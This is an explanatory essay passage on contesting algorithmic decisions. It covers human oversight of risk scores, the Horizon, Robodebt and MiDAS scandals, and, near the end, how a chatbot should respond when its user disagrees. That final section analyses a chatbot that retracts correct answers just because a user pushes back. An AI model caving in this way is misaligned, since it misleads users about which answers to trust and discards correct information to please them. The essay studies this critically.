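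For a rejected applicant, however, it is rational to want an appeal. If the appeal is free to her, she can only gain from it, and if she is qualified, it gives her an even chance of being reinstated. The burden falls on the employer, and on other applicants if the number of jobs is fixed. The fact that applicants want an appeal doesn't settle whether the employer ought to provide one.

Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the students who commented after their goal was fixed had nothing to gain. They seem to have wanted someone to hear them. That is reasonable, and a system's accuracy across a thousand applicants doesn't give a rejected applicant someone who will consider her own case and answer what she has to say about it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found similar concerns when they asked people about algorithmic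 decisions on matters such as loans and insurance. People objected to arbitrary treatment, generalisations and a loss of dignity.

People may also want to dispute the standard used to judge a decision accurate. A lender's score might correctly predict that people who have recently moved house are more likely to default. A borrower who moved to escape a violent partner could accept that prediction and still object to the lender using it against her. When Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would contest about a rejected loan, 28 named the factors behind the decision or the weight given to them, and 10 named the use of AI itself. Existing appeals may not allow such objections. As an article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, points out, it is often unclear on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm worked as its designers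 intended.

Wanting an appeal is not irrational in itself, even when accuracy doesn't require one. It would be irrational to want one whatever the consequences, for instance if hearing everyone delayed urgent payments by months. People can also be mistaken about what an appeal will give them. Lyons and colleagues found that people who made submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics often called for human review, but few considered whether procedures designed to catch human errors would suit algorithmic ones.

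The interest in respect also requires more than the appearance of a hearing. If people think better of an institution merely because they can appeal, the institution can benefit from an appeal process that never changes a decision, much as letting people make tiny adjustments to a poor model's forecasts can make them accept the model. But an agency doesn't respect a claimant by collecting objections that nobody reads. If she feels better because she has sent one, she is wrong about how the agency regards her, even if she never expected to get the money back.

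## When people can overrule an AI system, do they do it well?

The job seekers in the hiring study wanted a human to make the final decision, and some probably expected that human to correct the AI's mistakes. To do this well, an operator has to overrule many of the wrong outputs and few of the correct ones. In experiments, people who get an AI's advice usually decide better than people who don't, but worse than the AI alone. Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. Child-protection workers in one American county caught many errors in a risk score, while judges in several places have often jailed people despite a score-based recommendation to release them.

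### Following wrong outputs and overruling correct ones

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. When researchers gave pilots a false alert to shut down an engine, every pilot did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. People can also fail to act because a system has raised no alert, as when a nurse overlooks signs of sepsis in a patient whose automated risk score is low.

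Checking a system's outputs takes effort, and errors are rare. Suppose a caseworker needs 10 minutes to check each output of a system that is 99 per cent accurate. She would spend nearly 17 hours checking 100 outputs to find about one error. She may reasonably stop checking, especially if her manager counts the cases she closes. People also become less alert after a long run of correct outputs. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when controllers watched for conflicts without it.

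Someone who sees a system's risk estimate of 70 per cent before forming her own view tends to start from 70 and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Time pressure adds to the problem, because accepting the output is the quickest way to finish a case.

People also overrule correct outputs for other reasons. If a system is rarely wrong, many of the outputs that look wrong to an operator are correct, and she may never learn that she was mistaken. She may also hold a fact against someone without realising that the score already accounts for it. Experiments on algorithm aversion found that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

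The more likely failure seems to depend on the task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong.

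### The cost of contradicting a recommendation

An operator may also follow a recommendation she believes is wrong because she fears the consequences of contradicting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this by assuming that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the algorithm's advice. She might face an audit, public criticism or sharper regret.

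Take a caseworker whose system recommends stopping a benefit claim as fraudulent. Let *s* be the loss from stopping an honest claim and *q* the loss from paying a fraudulent one. Let *d* be the extra loss she suffers if she pays against the recommendation and the claim turns out to be fraudulent. If she puts the probability of fraud at *p*, she expects to lose *p*(*q* + *d*) by paying and (1 − *p*)*s* by stopping the claim. She therefore pays only if

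*p* ≤ *s*/(*s* + *q* + *d*)

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so that *s* and *q* are both 1. Without the extra loss, she pays when the probability of fraud is 50 per cent or less. If *d* is 2, she pays only when it is 25 per cent or less. If she has 100 flagged claims, each with a 40 per cent chance of being fraudulent, paying them all would produce about 40 mistakes and stopping them all about 60, so the agency would want her to pay. But her loss from each mistaken payment is 3, so her total loss would be about 120 if she paid them all and 60 if she stopped them all. She therefore stops all 100, although she thinks each claimant is probably honest.

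This caseworker has no automation bias, since she weighs the evidence correctly. Training her to spot errors would not help, because she has already spotted them. As *d* grows, she overrules the system only when she is almost certain it is wrong, so her few overrulings are nearly always right. A manager who reviewed only those cases would think her judgement was excellent and would miss the errors she let through.

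Advice can still help someone who is very reluctant to contradict it. In one example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the human and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm gives a warning if its own number is above one half, and the human gets no other information from it. With the parameters *s* and *q* set to 1, the human is right 75 per cent of the time without advice and 87.5 per cent with it. If wrongly contradicting a warning carries an extra loss of 2, the human contradicts warnings less often and is right 85.9 per cent of the time. A human who never contradicts a warning is still right 81 per cent of the time.

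In other settings, though, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving people a recommendation can be worse than giving them none. If a caseworker would judge about 80 per cent of claims correctly alone, but is too afraid to contradict a score that is right about 60 per cent of the time, the agency would do better to hide the score from her.

### Experiments with risk scores

People also use risk scores badly when nobody will blame them for departing from the score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) trained a model to predict whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. The model used five facts, such as age and previous arrests, and was trained on the records of US defendants whom courts had released. The researchers then recruited 554 people online, who each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the same risk. Only some of them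 saw the model's estimate.

Participants earned more for better estimates, which were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.75. People without the model averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the model alone 0.807. Among defendants who did not offend or abscond, people without the model wrongly classed 17.7 per cent as likely to do so, compared with 14.8 per cent for people with it and 10.1 per cent for the model alone.

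None of these scores is impressive. About 30 per cent of the defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If the defendants in the experiment were similar, someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, slightly better than the people who had the model's help.

More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Of the 156 who described their strategy, 79 started from the model's estimate and adjusted it, which is consistent with anchoring. The 10 who copied the model's estimate scored highest, at 0.81, but that group is too small to prove much.

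Participants raised the estimate for 30 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones. Green and Chen found that these changes followed facts such as previous arrests and convictions rather than race itself. Those facts were more common among the black defendants, and the model's estimate already reflected them, so participants were counting them twice.

The experiment gave people little chance to do better than the model. They saw the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no useful information that the model lacked. A judge can question a defendant in court and may learn more that way.

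A risk score can also change decisions in ways that a test of accuracy would miss. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 people to consider either whether to release defendants or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some participants estimated risks and others made decisions, so the researchers could compare decisions about people who seemed equally risky. Seeing a score made the estimates more accurate, but it also changed how much weight people gave to risk when deciding. Those deciding on loans became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut the aid they approved by 8.3 per cent. Those deciding on release reacted more strongly to higher risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 per cent. Nobody had chosen more cautious lending as a policy, though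 one could defend it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. In over 95 per cent of the cases, the human made the final decision.

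When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one earlier experiment, each with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they must have overturned at least 5 per cent of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

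Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, so someone with AI would outperform someone without it about 65 per cent of the time. In the far fewer results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. This estimated shortfall is larger than the one in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap.

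These averages cover very different tasks, including creative ones that don't involve overruling an AI. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of them probably tested weaker models than people use now, and overruling a better model is less likely to improve the result.

### Warning people that an AI may be biased

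*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when they see how biased an AI is. The researchers asked 48 Americans to grant or refuse parole to candidates with profiles adapted from court records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and made exactly half of them right, so the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss.

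Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without the chart and 57 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that they overruled about 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 32 per cent of the correct ones without the chart, and 53 and 34 per cent with it. If anything, the chart made people slightly more sceptical of both good and bad advice. People who overruled at these rates would be less accurate than any AI that was right more than about 61 per cent of the time, though they might treat a better AI differently.

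The paper's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. On average, the gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with it and 11 with the chart. But the researchers measured these gaps over 8, 16 and 32 decisions respectively, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased participant who was right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could explain the whole improvement.

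Daish and colleagues also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 per cent without AI to 63 per cent with the chart. The first figure is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60 per cent of the time overall must have been right in more than half of their combined refusals. Participants who refused parole only once or twice and were wrong probably pulled the average down to 45 per cent.

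### How officials use the power to overrule

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Green and Chen, the assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, but the share that judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back. Judges must therefore have gone against the recommendation for at least 55 per cent of defendants.

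It is hard to say how often judges were right to overrule the risk assessment. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and judges may weigh things that the assessment leaves out. The racial disparity in their decisions is more worrying. Alex Albright's study of the Kentucky cases found that judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites other studies in which judges' departures from such tools favoured white defendants. Judges may sometimes know of relevant differences between defendants with the same rating, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole disparity.

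Police officers in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, even though they had no duty to follow it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that officers using the live system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

The best evidence that officials can overrule well comes from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there listen to reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records, that predicts whether a child will come to the attention of child protection again. The system marked families with the highest risk for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

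The county later found that a technical fault had fed wrong information into the score, often by recording zeros where the records showed something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers and their supervisors declined to investigate 34 per cent of all families marked as mandatory, and 43 per cent of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

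These decisions also seem to have been good. When workers investigated a family in that range whose score was too low, the agency later provided services in more than half of cases, compared with 15 per cent for the other families in the range. This test is imperfect because a social worker decides who receives services, and nobody visited the families the hotline had screened out.

The workers had some advantages over the participants in most experiments. They heard the call, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the correct records. The fault also produced errors that someone with those records could find. A worker might find it much harder to notice that the model gave too much weight to a parent's old arrest, because every fact in the file would be correct.

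In a more recent paper, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. That may be sensible, since a middling score is little help in deciding what to do.

Results can improve even when people depart from a tool's scores. In a field experiment in child protection, workers who had a risk tool became less likely to investigate families it rated as high risk and more likely to investigate those it rated as low risk. The tool would have looked like a failure if judged only by how often workers agreed with it, yet it seems to have reduced repeat allegations and racial disparities.

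### What an overruling rate can show

Organisations can easily count how often their staff overrule a system, but the number is hard to interpret. For example, two caseworkers might each overrule 10 outputs in 1,000. The first uses a system that is 99 per cent accurate, and she catches all 10 of its errors. The second uses a system that is 90 per cent accurate and overrules 10 outputs at random. On average, he catches one error, misses 99 and overrules nine correct outputs. A low rate could also come from someone like the frightened caseworker in the model, who sees many errors but corrects only the most obvious.

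A high override rate doesn't prove independent judgement either. Participants in the parole experiment rejected the AI's recommendation about 41 per cent of the time, but still accepted half of its wrong advice. To find out whether people overrule well, an organisation needs to measure separately how often they overrule wrong outputs and how often they overrule correct ones. The fault in Allegheny County's system accidentally allowed something close to that comparison, because the researchers could work out which scores were wrong.

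Green cites guidance from European data protection regulators and the UK Information Commissioner's Office suggesting that if people agree with a system too often, the decisions are in effect fully automated. That suspicion is reasonable when the system is poor, but staff who tried to disagree regularly with a very accurate system would mostly replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

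Green reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and told to check.

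On this view, the policies fail to help and also do harm. A government with doubts about an algorithm can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker or judge rather than on the managers who chose the system or the company that sold it. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

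One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and the judge then needs to know when to believe it.

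Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that developers and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does or whether their involvement has any effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a different lesson from Allegheny County. Every system will sometimes be wrong, and people there who could overrule it limited the damage. Green mentions their result but weighs it against a larger number of discouraging ones. Counting studies is unfair to human oversight, because many of the discouraging experiments gave laypeople a few facts that the algorithm already had. We can learn little from them about officials who have their own information and time to use it. But such information isn't enough by itself, since judges have it too and their departures from risk scores have often widened racial disparities.

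Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping, but the complaint about excusing bad systems doesn't depend on it. Allegheny's workers still investigated 57 per cent of the families whom the fault had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, but the county could not have defended leaving the fault in place by saying that its staff would catch the errors.

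The workers had also learned to screen calls before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later, who have never worked without the score, would catch as many errors.

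## What happened when institutions treated a computer's output as beyond dispute?

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County could look up the correct records when a score seemed wrong, and had some power to act on what they found. Postmasters in the United Kingdom, benefit recipients in Australia and unemployed workers in Michigan mostly could do neither. Public bodies there treated a computer's figures as proof of debt or dishonesty, and kept doing so long after people began to complain.

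None of these systems was AI in the modern sense. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt depended on a division sum, and MiDAS followed rules that programmers had written. But their errors lasted so long mainly because of how the institutions treated complaints, and an institution can treat complaints about a neural network the same way. A person complaining about a neural network would probably have a harder time, since an expert can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular step.

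### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the postmaster who ran the branch under contract. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes produced shortfalls that didn't exist, and that before the first branch went live, some Fujitsu employees already knew this could happen.

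The High Court examined several of these bugs in *Bates v Post Office*. In 2015 a postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, scanned in a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen didn't clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon ended up recording £32,000, which left her £24,000 short on paper.

Postmasters could not overrule Horizon, which had no function for recording that they disputed a shortfall. To keep trading, they had to pay the money or agree to settle it later, and then dispute it by telephone. They could also defend themselves in court, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence they needed. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Bridlington, fought a claim for about £25,000 without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and an order to pay £321,000 in legal costs bankrupted him.

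Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office also brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, using Horizon data to argue that money was missing and that only dishonesty could explain it. Some postmasters had signed accounts that concealed a shortfall they couldn't explain, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The inquiry thinks lawyers probably advised many of those charged with both theft and false accounting to plead guilty to the latter, because a theft conviction would almost certainly bring a heavier sentence. Anyone who trusted Horizon would have seen each guilty plea as confirmation that the money was gone.

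According to the inquiry, postmasters started complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could produce false data. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, including many who were never charged but repaid losses that didn't exist. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry couldn't establish the cause of these deaths but considers the connection a real possibility.

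The truth came out because the postmasters organised. They formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office together. In 2019 the High Court accepted their main arguments in two judgments. According to Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

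Lord Beamish was speaking about another unresolved case, involving a program called Capture that some branches used before Horizon. Capture ran from floppy disks and also had faults. The government has agreed to compensate its victims, but the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

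### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who used a computer-produced document as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this rule on the recommendation of the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence can show that it may not have been, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Commission consulted the Post Office, among other prosecuting organisations, about the change in 1995.

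Computers usually work, which makes the presumption seem reasonable, but a system's general accuracy can be a poor guide to the cases that reach court. Suppose accounting software gets the books right at 99.9 per cent of 10,000 branches in a given month and shows a false shortfall at the other 10, and that someone steals from 10 branches that month. Leaving aside honest counting mistakes, half of the shortfalls are then false, so the chance that any given shortfall reflects theft is only 50 per cent.

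A defendant can rebut the presumption only with some evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists obstacles to doing so, including reluctance to disclose records, high costs, and a lack of technical knowledge among defendants, lawyers and judges. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

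Some lawyers and officials think the presumption gets too much of the blame. When the government opened its call for evidence in January 2025, it attributed the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, but the presumption made it easier for prosecutors to win without disclosing their records. If they had been required to prove that Horizon worked, they would have needed to produce some records of its faults, or lie about them, even if the postmaster didn't know what to ask for.

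Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The justice minister Baroness Levitt opposed the amendment on 10 March 2026. She cited an estimate that prosecutors rely on computer evidence in 90 per cent of criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). She argued that if they had to prove each device reliable, the courts could soon grind to a halt, and a rape prosecution might fail because a foreign social media company would not certify that its platform had worked.

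Her warning is serious but may be overstated. The amendment required no proof for evidence that nobody challenged, so the extra work it created would depend on how often defence lawyers raised weak challenges. The minister, a former defence lawyer, expected them to do so often. In its call for evidence, the government had suggested a narrower reform, limited to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and fraud alerts. That reform would have left out text messages, social media posts, photographs and breathalyser readings. Experts disagree about where to draw the line, but the narrower reform would exclude the messages in the minister's example. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

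Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law in May 2026. The government plans to ask the independent committee that writes the criminal courts' rules to require more disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. Court rules are quicker to make and amend than statutes. But the plan leaves the presumption in place, and it covers only criminal cases, so it would not have helped Castleton. The minister promised further talks about civil claims.

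The research project Probable Futures calls for developers and prosecutors to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable, and for prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology can be evidence in a defendant's favour. These changes matter more for a face-matching program than for an accounting program. A face-matching program can pick out the wrong person while working as its makers intended, so presuming that it was "operating correctly" does little to show that the match is right.

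### Robodebt

Australia bases many benefits on a person's fortnightly income, but its tax office holds annual income figures. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the recipient had reported. A mismatch could automatically produce a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

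The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a student has no income from July to December and claims benefits, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. Her income for the tax year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income for 13 fortnights, but averaging makes it look as though she concealed A$13,000. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an expert who advised the later Royal Commission (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation).

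Recipients could correct the figures, ask the department for a review, or appeal to a tribunal, but they often needed to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The Royal Commission, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, called this unreasonable because nobody had warned them at the time that they would need such records. Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Now a recipient who had lost her payslips could end up with a debt because she couldn't disprove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters.

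Appeals worked for many people who reached the tribunal. Its members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't routinely publish decisions at that level. The department could cancel that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends publishing such decisions when they raise important points and making sure senior officials see them.

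LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that in January and February 2015, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services warned its sister department that the law would need changing. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading. By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, but according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

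By then, the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The amount collected is smaller because many people had not yet paid, or had paid only part of what the department demanded.

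Two test cases ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. This helped her, but it left the judge no dispute to decide and postponed a ruling that would have helped everyone else. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the court made orders to that effect.

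### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' statements with employers' records and flagged differences as possible fraud. One of its methods repeated the Robodebt mistake on a smaller scale by spreading the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter. A person who lost her job in February could therefore appear to have been working while she claimed benefits in March.

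In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the procedure. MiDAS sent flagged claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally provided false information. If they didn't reply within 10 days, the program could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

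Claimants had 30 days to contest the finding, but the agency often sent its questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed. The notices also gave little idea of what the person had supposedly done, which made even a prompt reply difficult.

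In 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It later reviewed 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups included about 44,000 false findings of fraud, although some people received more than one.

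Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the comparison is rough because the cases staff handled may have differed from the start. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were false, so a claimant would have had little reason to be reassured that a person had looked at her file.

Compensation took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year, seven years after the agency stopped the automatic findings.

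### How complaints lost their force

An official who believes in a system has some excuse for dismissing one postmaster's complaint, which is weak evidence of a bug because a thief would also blame the computer. Suppose the official starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the software is sound, and that a complaint is only 1.2 times as likely if the software is faulty. After one complaint the odds should fall to about 83 to 1, too small a change to justify acting. After 25 independent complaints they should be roughly even. An official who weighs each complaint separately against the original 99 to 1 will dismiss all 25 and remain as confident as before.

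Complaints in a real case are never fully independent, because people may read about a fault in the newspaper and blame it for their own mistakes. That would justify giving each new complaint less weight, but not ignoring the first hundred.

The procedures also made people's failure to dispute an output look like support for it. A postmaster who repaid a false shortfall seemed to accept that it was real. Michigan treated claimants who never saw the questionnaire as fraudsters by default, and Australia treated people without old payslips as debtors. Each institution's records couldn't reveal most of its errors, just as a lender's records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Officials who consulted those records would have found many reasons to keep trusting the system.

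Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. If Post Office employees knew about the bugs, they were relying on Horizon's figures without trusting them. Robodebt was a budget measure, so its sponsors had a financial reason not to examine it closely, and some officials had seen the legal warnings. The lack of an effective way to dispute the output was useful to people in that position because it let them keep defending a system they had reason to doubt.

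The Australian case also suggests that a right of appeal is not enough. Recipients could appeal to an independent tribunal, which often ruled in their favour, but the scheme continued because nobody with the power to end it had to act on those rulings. In the United Kingdom and Michigan, too, the general fault became impossible to deny only when people brought a case about the system rather than one person's debt.

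### The trouble with arguing from scandals

These cases are well known because the systems failed badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often systems fail when people can't challenge them. Suppose 1,000 public bodies each use one such system, and three scandals emerge. That could happen if 3 systems were seriously wrong and all of them came to light, or if 300 were and only 1 in 100 of those came to light.

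Scandals can make computer failures seem either more or less common than they are. They make failure look typical because public inquiries investigate software that has failed, while most of the computer evidence that courts accept without question, such as security camera footage, is probably sound. But scandals also leave out failures that nobody has discovered. Exposing these three took hundreds of organised postmasters, test cases brought by legal aid lawyers, and a trade union. A faulty system that harms a few hundred scattered people may never face that kind of opposition.

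The cases also don't show how much difference a better way of disagreeing would have made, because they include no similar systems that had one. To find out, researchers would need to compare many systems with and without effective appeals, checking a random sample of each system's outputs against the facts. Michigan's review came close to this for a single system, but only after the claimants had sued.

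## How should a chatbot or AI agent respond when its user disagrees?

Postmasters had no button for disputing a shortfall that Horizon showed them, but someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can say so, ignore it or close the window. That freedom helps only people who can tell which answers to reject.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and it wrongly says yes. She cannot tell from the wording that the answer is wrong, because language models write just as fluently when they are mistaken. She may also be unable to trace the claim to a source. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that training does not preserve a model's access to its sources, so users must verify its claims themselves. Many chatbots now search the web and link to pages, but a link helps only if the tenant opens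 it and the page supports the answer. If she objects, the chatbot can produce ten more arguments in seconds, and she could spend an evening checking them.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, may act before its user has time to disagree. If a tenant asks it to sort out her deposit, it could email the landlord and accept his terms before she has read anything.

### Why backing down doesn't help

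Making a chatbot give way when its user objects doesn't help her judge its answers if it retracts right and wrong ones equally often. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and its user replies "Are you sure?" to every one. If it retracts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it stands by 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The answers it stands by are then right 80 per cent of the time, and so are the answers it retracted. If the user believes the retractions, she loses 40 right answers.

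Now suppose that, when challenged, the assistant retracts 10 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. It stands by 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so the answers it stands by are right about 92 per cent of the time. It retracts 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so the answers it retracts were right only about 36 per cent of the time. The user can therefore use the retractions to decide which answers to look up elsewhere.

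The difference comes from the ratio between the two retraction rates. Let *r* be the share of right answers that the assistant retracts and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

odds that a retracted answer was right = original odds × *r*/*w*

In the second case, the original odds of 4 to 1 fall to 4 to 7. If *r* and *w* are equal, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however often the assistant retracts, so an assistant that always retracts is as uninformative as one that never does.

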